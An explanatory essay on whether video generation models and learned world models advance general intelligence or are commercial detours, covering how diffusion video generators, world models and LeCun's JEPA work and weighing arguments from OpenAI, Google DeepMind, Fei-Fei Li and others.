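# Do Video Generation and World Models Contribute to General Intelligence, or Are They Commercial Detours?

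## What video generators and world models are, and what would count as contributing to general intelligence

A video generation model is a neural network that produces video, usually from a written description or a still image. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change, especially as a result of actions. Engineers developed video generators to make footage and world models to help machines decide what to do. In 2024 OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a form of world simulation. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recounts the debate this started over whether such a system is a world model.

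That debate is now also about general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Several laboratories treat video generators and simulators as a route to it. Others think the route is a different kind of prediction, or language, and some regard video as a business that takes chips and people away from research. Much of the disagreement is about what each kind of model has to learn in order to do well in training.

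### How a video generator works

Commercial generators now make clips long enough to hold a scene. Seedance 2.5 produces 30 seconds of video with sound in a single pass and accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as reference material (ByteDance Seed, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026). Google's newest model makes 15-second clips, according to Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026).

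The companies disclose little about how these products work. Google DeepMind describes the earlier Gemini Omni Flash only as "a transformer-based model" that handles text, images, video and audio. Published models, however, are very similar to one another. *SQuad* (2026), a paper on making video generation cheaper, describes current text-to-video generators as "almost universally" latent diffusion transformers, and *Moving Alphabet* (2026) calls much the same design the "standard recipe". A reasonable guess is that the closed models use some variant of it. The technical report *Wan* (2025), on Alibaba's open model, gives enough numbers to work through an example of this design.

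A clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels contains about 224 million numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. That is far too many to model directly, so engineers first train a variational autoencoder to compress clips. It consists of two networks, an encoder that turns the clip into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and a decoder that rebuilds the clip from that grid. Training penalises differences between the original and rebuilt clips, and also keeps the latents close to a standard bell curve. Wan's encoder shrinks the clip eightfold in height and width and fourfold in time, except for the first frame, which it shrinks only in space. It stores 16 numbers at each point of the resulting grid, which leaves about 4.8 million numbers, a forty-sixth of the original count.

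This latent is still a kind of picture, because the decoder has to recover hair, texture and lettering from it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, favours a different approach with a similar name, latent prediction, in which a network predicts an abstract encoding of the future that never has to be decoded into pixels.

Wan then divides the latent grid into patches two points high, two wide and one time step deep. It turns each patch into a token, the unit a transformer works on, much as a language model works on fragments of words. The 81-frame clip becomes 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens. A transformer with full attention relates every token to every other, about 5.7 billion pairs in each layer, which is a large part of why generating video takes so much compute.

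The transformer also takes in the user's prompt, which a separate text encoder turns into numbers that feed into every block of the network. During training the prompts are captions, and Wan's developers generated many of theirs with a captioning model built on Qwen, a large language model. Some of a video generator's ability to match words with events therefore comes from language models and can't be credited to video alone.

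What the transformer learns is to remove noise. Generating data by reversing a gradual corruption with noise is known as diffusion, and flow matching is the variant that most current models use. The training program takes the latent of a real clip, mixes it with random noise, and adjusts the network until its output points from the noise towards the clip:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,x_1,\,c,\,t}\,\big\|\,u_\theta(x_t,c,t)-(x_1-x_0)\,\big\|^2,\qquad x_t=t\,x_1+(1-t)\,x_0$$

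- $x_1$ is the latent of a real training clip, and $x_0$ is random noise of the same shape.
- $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture: 0 is pure noise and 1 is the clean clip.
- $x_t$ is the mixture itself, the noisy latent that the network receives.
- $c$ stands for the conditions, such as the encoded caption or a first frame.
- $u_\theta$ is the transformer's output, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights.
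- $x_1-x_0$ is the correct answer, the straight line from this noise to this clip. The literature calls it the velocity.
- $\|\cdot\|^2$ adds up the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages them over clips, captions, noise and values of $t$.

To make a new clip, the program fills a latent grid with noise, then repeatedly runs the transformer to get a velocity and moves the latent a small step in that direction. *SQuad* treats 50 steps as standard. Each step usually runs the transformer twice, with and without the prompt, and uses the difference to strengthen the prompt's influence. The decoder then turns the finished latent into frames. The program generates all the frames together, and in some models the end of a clip influences its beginning.

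### What a world model predicts instead

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, break a world model into three parts. The observation is the raw input, such as a camera frame. The state is a compact summary of whatever in the environment bears on the future. The dynamics are the rule that leads from one state to the next:

$$S_{t+1}=f(S_t,A_t)$$

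Here $A_t$ is the action at time $t$, and $f$ is a learned function. In flow matching, $t$ measured the amount of noise, but here it is the time step in the environment. Many versions also predict a reward, so an agent can tell good futures from bad ones. The network usually has to infer the state from a history of observations, since one frame does not show, for example, how fast something is moving.

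A ball resting at the 2-metre mark on a frictionless table illustrates the contrast. If a push sends it right at 1 metre a second, it reaches the 3-metre mark after one second, while an equal push to the left takes it to the 1-metre mark in the same time.

For the world model, the starting state is position 2 and velocity 0, and the action is a push of +1 or −1. The correct next state is (3, 1) after a push to the right and (1, −1) after a push to the left. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded next states. A network that ignored the push could do no better than predict the average, a stationary ball at position 2, which would be wrong by a metre every time. To reduce the error further, it has to learn how the push changes the ball's state.

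In a simplified version of the video generator, the latent is a single number, the ball's position in the last frame. Every clip has the caption "a hand pushes the ball", but half the clips end at 3 and half at 1. For a clip that ends at 3, with a noise value of 0.4 and $t$ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.7, and the correct velocity is 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. The transformer receives only the 1.7, the 0.5 and the caption, which doesn't give the direction of the push. The 1.7 could also have come from a clip that ends at 1, with a noise value of 2.4 and a velocity of −1.4. Noise that large is rare, so the odds are about 94 to 6 in favour of the clip that ends at 3. As *VideoAWR* (2026) sets out for flow matching in general, the output with the lowest expected error is the average of the possible targets, which here, weighted by those odds, is about 2.4.

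With pure noise, at $t=0$, the two endings are equally likely and the average points at 2, where no ball ever stops. The generator still doesn't produce a ball at 2, because each small step makes one ending more likely. In this example, starting noise above zero leads to 3 and starting noise below zero leads to 1. The random draw therefore determines the ending, as the push does in the world model. A generator can score perfectly on this data by reproducing where pushed balls stop and how often, without having to connect a particular push with its result.

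Real footage contains more information than one number. It shows the hand as well as the ball, so a network that has to make all the frames consistent may well learn that balls roll away from the hand that pushes them. The example therefore shows only what the training objective guarantees, and a large network may learn more. Captions make it even harder to tell what a model has learned. Wang and colleagues point out that when a generated apple falls, it is unclear whether the model has captured the scene's dynamics or simply followed a prompt that mentioned falling.

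The gap between the two objectives is easy to narrow by adding actions to the conditions $c$. *SCOPE* (2026) does this with the player's actions in first-person shooter games, starting from a video generator with about five billion parameters and keeping flow matching as the training method. *PAIWorld* (2026) does it with a robot's movements, which it draws as maps and stacks on the noisy latent. In the ball example, if $c$ includes the push, every clip with a push to the right ends at 3. The outcome is no longer ambiguous, and the generator has become a world model. If it also generates, step by step, what a user or agent would see next in response to their actions, it is an interactive world model.

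World models and video generators still differ in memory. Older world models carry a state forward and update it. Most video generators have no such variable, and Wang and colleagues describe them as treating the history of frames as the state. That history grows with every second of video, and if a model keeps only the most recent frames, it can lose all record of a ball that rolled behind a screen. Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, more generously describe a video generator as a hidden world model plus a renderer that draws its states. They concede that in practice the two form one undivided mapping from input to video, so experiments are needed to determine whether anything like a state exists inside.

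### How the term came to cover so much

The idea of a world model predates AI research. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about blocks on a table, but its methods did not scale to messier settings. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on the idea, arguing that "the world is its own best model".

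Machine learning revived the idea of a world model. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an added module, the world model, that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. According to Zidan and colleagues, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that a generative network could learn a compressed version of an environment without labels, and that an agent could then learn to act entirely inside simulations the network produced. Fortune (2026) traces many of today's world-model projects to that paper. However, in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell says that AI has used world models since the 1950s.

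In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, "world model" still refers narrowly to a function that predicts the next state, together with one that predicts the reward. Elsewhere the term is used more broadly. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* applies it to reconstructions of a filmed scene in three dimensions plus time. The article also quotes Angjoo Kanazawa, of Berkeley, saying that "the LLM already has a very good world model", although a large language model need not have processed any video. In the financial press, 新华网's *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化* (2026), an article on the website of China's Xinhua news agency, describes the start-up Shengshu as both a video-model firm and a "general world model" company.

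Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has objected for some time to loose use of the term "world model". *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) argues that the term has no rigorous definition, and that people who attribute a world model to a system should say what questions the model ought to be able to answer. Her criticism was sharper by August 2026. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports that she thinks the term has become a stand-in for everything current AI lacks, and that she worries the industry will use it as a label for whatever separates today's systems from general intelligence. If "world model" means "the missing ingredient", then general intelligence needs one by definition, and we learn nothing about video from saying so.

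### Four things "contribute" can mean

The word "contribute" is also ambiguous. People can use it to make at least four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The representation claim is that training on video builds internal representations (information held in a network's activations) that a general model can use. Yue and colleagues describe a similar aim for the whole line of work, which is to acquire structured knowledge of the world that improves how agents perceive, reason and plan. Stating this aim doesn't show that it has been achieved, and two of the six authors work on Kling, the commercial video generator of the Chinese company Kuaishou. The most direct test would be to train two general models, identical except that only one is trained on video, and compare them on tasks that don't involve video. A probe, a small model trained to read a quantity such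 as an object's speed from a network's activations, gives weaker support because it can show that the information is present but not that it helps with anything else.

The reasoning claim is that the video model solves problems by itself. For example, given a picture of a maze as the first frame, it generates a video that shows a path through the maze. The claim could be true even if nothing learned from video ever helped a language model. But as in the apple example, the prompt may have supplied part of the solution.

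The simulator claim is that a learned simulator might help agents in two ways. It might train a policy, the part of an agent that chooses actions, by letting it practise on imagined events, or it might guide an agent already at work by predicting where each available action would lead. The test is whether the agent does better in the real environment than it would have done with the same effort spent another way, and how good the video looks matters little. Even a simulator with small errors can fail this test, because errors compound over a long rollout, a sequence of future states predicted one after another.

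The last claim, about funding, is that video products earn money that pays for research, regardless of what the models learn. Wen Yuanxu, who runs product and operations at Kling, told 新华网 that commercial value should feed back into research and development, which would in turn create more commercial value. Kling took in more than 650 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, over four times as much as a year earlier. But the same article lists high computing costs among the industry's common problems, so that revenue may not leave a profit. Spending a surplus only on better video would not advance general intelligence, so the claim holds only if some of the surplus funds other research.

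### What would make video a detour

Here, a "detour" means work that advances general capability less than the same resources would have if spent on the best alternative. A detour in this sense can still contribute to general intelligence.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips for a month. Using them for video would raise its models' scores on some broad test of competence by 2 points, while using them for language-based reasoning would raise the scores by 5. Video is then a detour, because it contributes 2 points but leaves the models 3 points below what they could have reached. Now suppose the video product earns enough to rent another 2,000 chips, and the laboratory uses those for reasoning with the same return. The video route then yields 2 + 10 = 12 points instead of 5, so it is no longer a detour. This reversal depends on more chips being available to rent. A laboratory that is short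 of money gains from a profitable video product, but one that has money and cannot get more chips loses the use of those it assigns to video.

The verdict can therefore differ between laboratories, and between years at the same laboratory. It is also hard for outsiders to reach, because nobody can observe the research that a company did not do. The verdict concerns only general capability, so a tool that does not contribute to it may still be well worth building because it makes films cheaper.

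Four positions dominate the debate:

- Learning to simulate the world, from video and other sensory data at large scale, is a path to general intelligence, and Google DeepMind is its most prominent backer.
- Machines need world models, but they should predict abstract encodings of the future and leave the pixels alone, as LeCun maintains.
- Language-based reasoning models are enough to reach general intelligence, with video at most a useful extra.
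- Video generation is a commercial detour, which laboratories pursue for revenue and attention at the expense of capability.

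## The view that learning to simulate the world leads to general intelligence

The belief that learning to simulate the world leads to general intelligence reached a wide public in February 2024, when OpenAI presented the first Sora. OpenAI's technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), called the scaling of video models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". The report did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the product page presented Sora as a foundation for models that can understand and simulate the real world, and called this ability "an important milestone for achieving AGI", as quoted by Tyler Wilde in PC Gamer.

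OpenAI's evidence consisted of sample clips from Sora. As the camera moved, people and scenery shifted as they would in three-dimensional space, and objects often persisted when out of view. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora generated both the game world and the player's movements. OpenAI had built in no rules about objects or three dimensions, and attributed these abilities to scale. It also listed failures, such as glass that did not shatter properly and objects that appeared from nowhere. Sample clips show what a model can do, but not how often it does it. The Minecraft example also falls short of a world model, because Sora generated the player's moves itself and a user could not see what a different move would have led to.

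OpenAI's launch post for the next version, *Sora 2 is here* (September 2025), gave a better example. When a basketball player missed a shot, earlier video models might move the ball into the hoop anyway because the prompt specified a basket. In Sora 2, the ball would rebound off the backboard. OpenAI was right to emphasize this, because an agent learns nothing about shooting by practising in a world where every shot goes in.

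Bill Peebles, then head of the Sora team, explained in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, why he expected more such progress. He argued that a language model needs an internal representation of how the world works to predict the next token well. He expected the same of models trained on video, which records the world directly. He said he wouldn't be surprised if video alone were "kind of AGI complete for building a general purpose world simulator", by which he seems to have meant that video contains everything such a simulator needs. He was less sure which other kinds of data would help. He also said that the team chose some of its data to keep the model fun, since people love generating anime, which doesn't always follow real physics.

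### Google DeepMind's version

OpenAI closed the Sora product in April 2026, and the best-known advocate of the view is now Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind. He was Google DeepMind's chief executive until August 2026 and is now its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He concentrates on AGI strategy and science, while Koray Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini, the company's main family of models.

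Around Google's I/O conference in May 2025, Hassabis wrote that the company was working to turn Gemini into a world model that could plan and imagine new experiences by simulating aspects of the world. At the 2026 conference, Google announced Gemini Omni. In *9 demos of Gemini Omni and Gemini 3.5 in action*, Thompson (2026) describes it as a model that can "create anything from any input, starting with video". The demonstrations show video editing, such as turning a sculpture into bubbles, and none concerns AGI.

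Hassabis gives Omni a larger role. In June 2026 Semafor's Reed Albergotti asked him whether AGI will come from text-based models that might soon improve themselves, such as Anthropic's Mythos, or requires a multimodal approach, which adds images, sound and video. According to the Chinese transcript in 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), he replied that Google DeepMind pursues several routes at once and pushes each as far as it can. He named code, Gemini, Omni and the video generator Veo, and said that the media models matter for getting AI to understand the world around it. He said that a complete AGI must understand the physical world, and that robots and assistants in smart glasses clearly need that ability.

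Hassabis's answer is more cautious than 凤凰网's introduction, which says he doubts that text-only models can lead to AGI. His answer leaves open how far they might get. If a "complete" AGI includes physical understanding by definition, his statement has the same weakness as the loose uses of "world model" that Mitchell objects to, and we learn nothing about video from it. But Hassabis also said that Omni and Veo eventually feed back into Google's foundation models. This is the representation claim, and it can be tested.

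He also draws on neuroscience. His 2007 research concerned the hippocampus, a brain region best known for its role in memory, and 凤凰网 reports that he regards human imagination as a kind of physical simulator. The comparison supports simulation in general better than it supports video generation, because a person can imagine a cup falling off a table without picturing the colour of every point on the cup.

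Hassabis does not think simulation is enough by itself. He told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy* that nobody had yet worked out how to get AI to learn continuously, and that AI also needed better memory and more efficient use of context.

Google DeepMind ties Genie 4 to AGI more directly than any of its other products. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced it on October 27 as a real-time interactive simulation with sound. A user supplies a description or an image, then explores the scene as the model generates it, and can type instructions to change the weather or add a character. On its *Genie 4* product page, the company calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". It argues that training and testing agents in more realistic environments brings their use in the physical world closer. The company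 had already made this case for the previous version. The abstract of a keynote talk, NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, refers to training agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments".

The company acknowledges several limits in Genie 4. The model supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, and details and objects can drift, especially in longer runs or after several complicated edits. Simulating interactions between several independent agents remains a research problem, and the model cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. Legible text often appears only if the user included the words in the opening description, and the sound is sometimes wrong. The one-minute limit is surprising because Google had described Genie 3 as consistent for "minutes of continuous interaction". The time may be shorter because of the added sound and greater realism.

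It is also hard to say how much of Genie 4's competence comes from video. Google DeepMind says Omni keeps the simulation's appearance and behaviour realistic, while other Gemini models do some of the reasoning that keeps it coherent. In one robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a step-by-step plan and passes it to Genie 4 as captions while the scene runs. If the simulated robot then does things in a sensible order, that may be because of Argon's plan rather than anything Genie 4 learned from video.

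### Whether predicting video requires a model of its causes

Three arguments support the view, and they don't depend on any particular product. One of them, which Peebles made for language and video alike, concerns prediction:

1. In training, a video model is rewarded only for predicting better.
2. What happens in a video depends on causes, such as the weight of objects and the intentions of people.
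3. Beyond some level of accuracy, a model can improve only by representing those causes.
4. So a model with enough video and computing power will come to represent how the world works.

Runway, which sells video generation, presents the third step as a necessity in *Universal World Simulator*: "To predict the next frame, a video model must learn how the world works."

This view has some merit, because no training set contains every way a glass can fall, and a network needs less capacity to store one general rule than a million separate examples. But a rule can fit every case in the data and still have nothing to do with what caused them.

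Suppose a planet moves around its sun in a circle and advances 30 degrees between one observation and the next. Its horizontal position then follows a simple rule:

$$x_{t+1}=1.73\,x_t-x_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ is the position at observation $t$, and 1.73 is twice the cosine of 30 degrees. The rule includes neither mass nor gravity. If the last two positions were 1 and 0.87, the rule correctly gives 0.5 for the next one, and it stays correct as long as nothing disturbs the planet. A network could work out the multiplier for any such planet from three earlier positions.

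If the sun's mass suddenly doubled, Newton's law predicts that the planet would fall inward to a third of its former distance before swinging out again. The rule still predicts the old circular orbit.

Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan ran a test of this kind in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next, and it did so very accurately. Newton's law had generated all of the orbits. It says that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

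$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

To test whether the network had learned this, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet. If the network had organised what it had learned around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the forces correctly in other cases, but its predictions were wrong. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to work out what law the predictions followed. The formula made no physical sense, and repeating the exercise with a different sample of solar systems produced a different formula.

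The study shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee a grasp of causes, so Runway's "must" is too strong. The study is weaker evidence about what large video models learn. Its transformer had seen only orbits, which are unusually easy to predict by shortcut because nothing interferes with them. In ordinary footage, people pick things up, drop them and get in each other's way, so a shortcut that works for one scene will often fail in the next. Supporters of the view can reasonably reply that varied data drives out shortcuts, but testing this requires measurements of real video generators.

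Vafa and his colleagues also gave leading language models of the time a version of the force task, with examples in the prompt. Like the networks trained only on positions, these models did not apply Newton's law correctly, though their training text must have stated it many times.

Eric Hal Schwartz makes a similar point about Genie 4 in TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*. According to the headline, creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one. This is a good reply to the argument from prediction, but it is weaker against Google's own reason for mentioning AGI, because an agent might learn something useful in a simulator that understands nothing.

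### What text leaves out

Another argument starts from the limits of text:

1. Models have needed more and more data to improve, and the supply of good text is limited.
2. People never write down much of what they know about the physical world.
3. Video records a lot of this knowledge, and there is far more video than anyone has used.
4. So a model that is meant to be generally intelligent should learn from video as well as text.

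In the Sequoia Capital interview, Peebles granted that video has much lower "intelligence per bit" than text, but argued that it holds more in total. He found it hard to imagine ever running out of video.

That concession matters a great deal when computing power is scarce. Alibaba's Wan model turns an 81-frame clip, about five seconds of video, into 75,600 tokens. For a language model, that many tokens would cover a short novel of more than 50,000 words. The clip is worth training on if a laboratory has run out of good text and has chips to spare. A laboratory short of chips would benefit only if the clip taught the model as much as the novel would, which seems unlikely for most clips.

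The third premise also needs qualification, because video leaves out physical knowledge too. A film of a hand holding an egg shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press. A robot may have to learn that from sensors in its own hand.

Fei-Fei Li's version of the argument relies less on the quantity of data. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the deep-learning boom, and later co-founded the company World Labs. In the essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025), Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and argues that they lack spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, imagine and act in space. Li thinks this ability underlies abstract thought as well as movement, and gives the example of Watson and Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA by building physical models of it. Li also points out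 that the multimodal models of 2025 were barely better than chance at judging distances and sizes, though later models may well have improved.

Li wants world models that generate consistent worlds, accept many kinds of input and predict what follows from an action. The worlds must be consistent in geometry as well as appearance, so that a room stays the same when the viewer turns around and comes back. World Labs' product, Marble, therefore builds persistent three-dimensional scenes. Li is arguing for models of space, and video generation is only one possible way to build them.

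Runway goes further and argues that language models will not solve the hardest problems in fields such as medicine and energy, because text only distils what people already know. This is hard to accept as it stands. In the same interview where he made the case for video, Peebles mentioned that GPT-5 Pro was improving known bounds in convex optimisation, a branch of mathematics. A model trained largely on text can reach new results if it can reason from what it has read. Runway's argument is stronger for questions that reasoning can't settle without new observations, such as how a new material behaves under strain, although old footage won't contain those answers either.

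Even if all three premises hold, they imply only that a general model should learn from video. It could do that without generating frames, either by answering questions about the video or by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next.

### What an agent has to foresee

The remaining argument is about action, and it is the closest to Google's case for Genie:

1. A generally intelligent agent can achieve many different goals, including ones it has not met before.
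2. To choose well among actions, such an agent has to foresee their results, so it needs a world model.
3. A learned simulator can provide that model, or a place in which to acquire it.
4. So building better simulators is progress towards general intelligence.

The second premise used to be a matter of opinion. Rodney Brooks thought that a robot could do without an internal model and look at the world instead. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proved a version of the premise.

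Their theorem concerns an idealised environment with a finite number of states and rules that never change. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. If $\delta$ is 0.1, for example, and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

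The proof extracts a world model from the agent by giving it bets. Suppose we want to know how likely a button is to light a lamp. We give the agent a goal it can meet by betting either that the lamp will light at most $k$ times in 100 presses or that it will light more than $k$ times. Its first move commits it to one bet. A competent agent picks the bet that is more likely to win. If it bets on "more" when $k$ is 69 and on "at most" when $k$ is 70, it is acting as if the probability were about 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete table of what each action leads to in each state, and the researchers only need to observe the agent's choices.

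The theorem limits how wrong the table can be:

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

- $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$.
- $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices.
- $n$ is the greatest number of steps in a goal.
- $\delta$ is the agent's allowed shortfall, as a fraction of the best possible success rate.

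If the true probability is 0.7 and $\delta$ is 0.1, goals of up to 11 steps guarantee an estimate within about 22 percentage points. The maximum error falls to about 7 points with 101 steps and 0.7 points with 10,001. The length of the goals matters more than the agent's skill. At 101 steps, the estimate is still within about 9 points for an agent with only half the best possible success rate. The result doesn't hold for agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and his colleagues show that such an agent can perform perfectly without its behaviour revealing any world model.

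This is good support for the second premise, at least in the idealised setting. The real world is not finite, fully visible or governed by rules the agent can count on to stay the same, and no existing agent does well on every goal. The word "contain" is also debatable, because the proof shows that an outsider could reconstruct a world model from the agent's choices, not that the agent consults one when it decides what to do.

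The theorem describes the world model a general agent ends up with but doesn't restrict how the agent acquires it, so it doesn't require anyone to train a video generator. An agent that learned entirely by trial and error, with no separate simulator and no video, would also satisfy it. The world model is a table of states, which need not be pictures. For example, an agent that manages a warehouse has to know which shelf a box will end up on, but it can ignore how light falls on the cardboard.

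The theorem also proves only that a general agent has a world model, not that a system with a world model is a general agent. A perfect simulator of the warehouse would still need something to choose the actions.

So the third premise needs its own support, and it is an empirical claim about the time and damage that training involves. Practice in the real world is slow, and a robot that learns by trial and error breaks things. A simulator that can produce any scene on request would avoid these problems, provided that what the agent learns there still works in the real world. Experiments with agents trained in Genie and similar models bear directly on whether it does. For now, the short length of the simulations is a difficulty. The goals that separate a general agent from a short-sighted one take many steps, and an agent in Genie 4 has about a minute to complete them.

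## The view that world models are needed but generating video is not

Yann LeCun agrees with Hassabis that a machine has to predict the results of its actions, and with Peebles that text leaves out too much of the world. But he doesn't think the machine should generate video. His slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University list "video generation systems" among the things world models should not be, along with world simulators and digital twins. He wants a world model to take in an action and predict its outcome as an abstract encoding that leaves out most of the detail.

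LeCun set out this position in *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), where he asked how machines could learn to predict the world by watching it, and how they could plan on several timescales at once. He proposed a form of latent prediction called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). He worked on JEPA at Meta until late 2025, then left to build it at a new company, AMI Labs, with a reported $1 billion from investors, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

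French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, an account of a July 2026 talk in Paris, reports LeCun's view that predicting the next word is tractable but predicting the next video frame pixel by pixel is not, because most of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese edition of a September keynote, gives the example of a camera filming the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, and the current frame doesn't contain that information. A video generator therefore has to make up something plausible. LeCun thinks that training a network to do this wastes effort on details nobody needs.

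He also dislikes the phrase "artificial general intelligence", because human intelligence is highly specialised. He would rather ask how fast a system learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn. The difference matters little here, since other people include competence at unfamiliar tasks in what they call general intelligence.

LeCun supports his case for learning from the senses by calculating that a four-year-old has taken in more data than a large language model. The model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which some two million optic nerve fibres each carried about one byte a second, or 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes in all. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks data will run out. But if most visual detail is unpredictable and irrelevant, as LeCun also argues, most of those bytes are of little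 use. The calculation also gives no reason to prefer one way of learning from video over another.

### What each objective penalises

Suppose a video shows a car driving past a tree on a windy day, and each frame consists of only 101 numbers: the car's position, which rises by 1 each frame, and the tilts of 100 leaves. Each leaf's tilt in the next frame will be +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever it was before.

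A model that predicts the frame directly and is trained to minimize squared error does best by putting every leaf at 0. Each leaf then adds 1 to the error, so the total is 100 even when the car is exactly right, and 101 if the model leaves the car where it was. Understanding how the car moves therefore reduces the error by only about 1%, and the predicted leaves are a blur. Early pixel predictors did produce blurry video, and LeCun himself worked on the problem in a 2016 paper.

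Blur is no longer a good objection, because current generators start from random noise and settle each leaf's tilt at +1 or −1. But their training still rewards modeling the leaves. In flow matching, when the mixture is half noise and half frame, a network that has learned only the average and spread of the leaves' tilts has an expected error of 200 on them. If it also learns that each tilt is always +1 or −1, the error falls to about 180. In this example, learning that the car moves, instead of assuming that it stays put, reduces error by only 4, about a fifth as much.

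In latent prediction, the encoder and the predictor are trained together. The error can't fall below 100 if the encoding contains all 101 numbers, but it can fall to 0 if the encoding contains only the car's position. Training therefore pushes the encoder to keep the car and drop the leaves, as LeCun wants.

The example favors his view, though, because the unpredictable details in it are also irrelevant. If a car might turn left or right at a junction, and nothing in the footage shows which, leaving the turn out of the encoding would also lower the error, even though the turn matters to a nearby cyclist. And a predictor that gives a single answer may predict the average of the two turns, which brings back the blur in another form. *VJEPA* (2026) points out that V-JEPA, Meta's version of JEPA for video, has a single-answer objective, and proposes predicting a probability distribution over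 future encodings instead.

### How JEPA works and why it can collapse

A worse problem is that the error also falls to 0 if the encoder outputs the number 7 for every frame, since the predictor then only has to output 7. Researchers call this collapse, and every JEPA needs some way to prevent it.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the defence that Meta used. Their training works as follows:

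1. A program cuts a clip into patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and hides large blocks of them.
2. The context encoder receives the visible patches and turns each into a list of numbers.
3. The target encoder receives the whole clip and does the same.
4. The predictor receives the context encoder's output and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the numbers that the target encoder produced for them.
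5. The program measures the difference and adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

In symbols, training minimises

$$\big\|\,P_\phi\big(\Delta_y,\,E_\theta(x)\big)-\mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big)\,\big\|_1$$

- $x$ is the visible part of the clip, and $y$ is the whole clip.
- $E_\theta$ is the context encoder, and $E_{\bar\theta}$ is the target encoder.
- $P_\phi$ is the predictor, and $\Delta_y$ marks the positions of the hidden patches.
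- $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences, here only for the hidden patches.
- $\mathrm{sg}$, short for stop-gradient, means that training treats the target encoder's output as fixed.

After each training step, the target encoder's weights move slightly towards those of the context encoder instead of being updated directly from the error. The target encoder is therefore a slow-moving average of the context encoder's past versions. A constant output would still give an error of 0, but this kind of training usually doesn't lead to one, for reasons that are not well understood. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) notes that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective.

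Their own model, a small one that predicts the next frame's encoding from the current one and an action, penalises collapse explicitly:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted encoding of the next frame, $z_{t+1}$ is the actual one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. SIGReg takes a batch of encodings $Z$, projects them onto 1,024 random directions, and measures how much the values along each direction differ from a standard bell curve. If every encoding is 7, the values have no spread and the penalty is large. In the car example, the encoder now has to vary its output, and the only way to do that without raising the prediction error is to encode the car's position.

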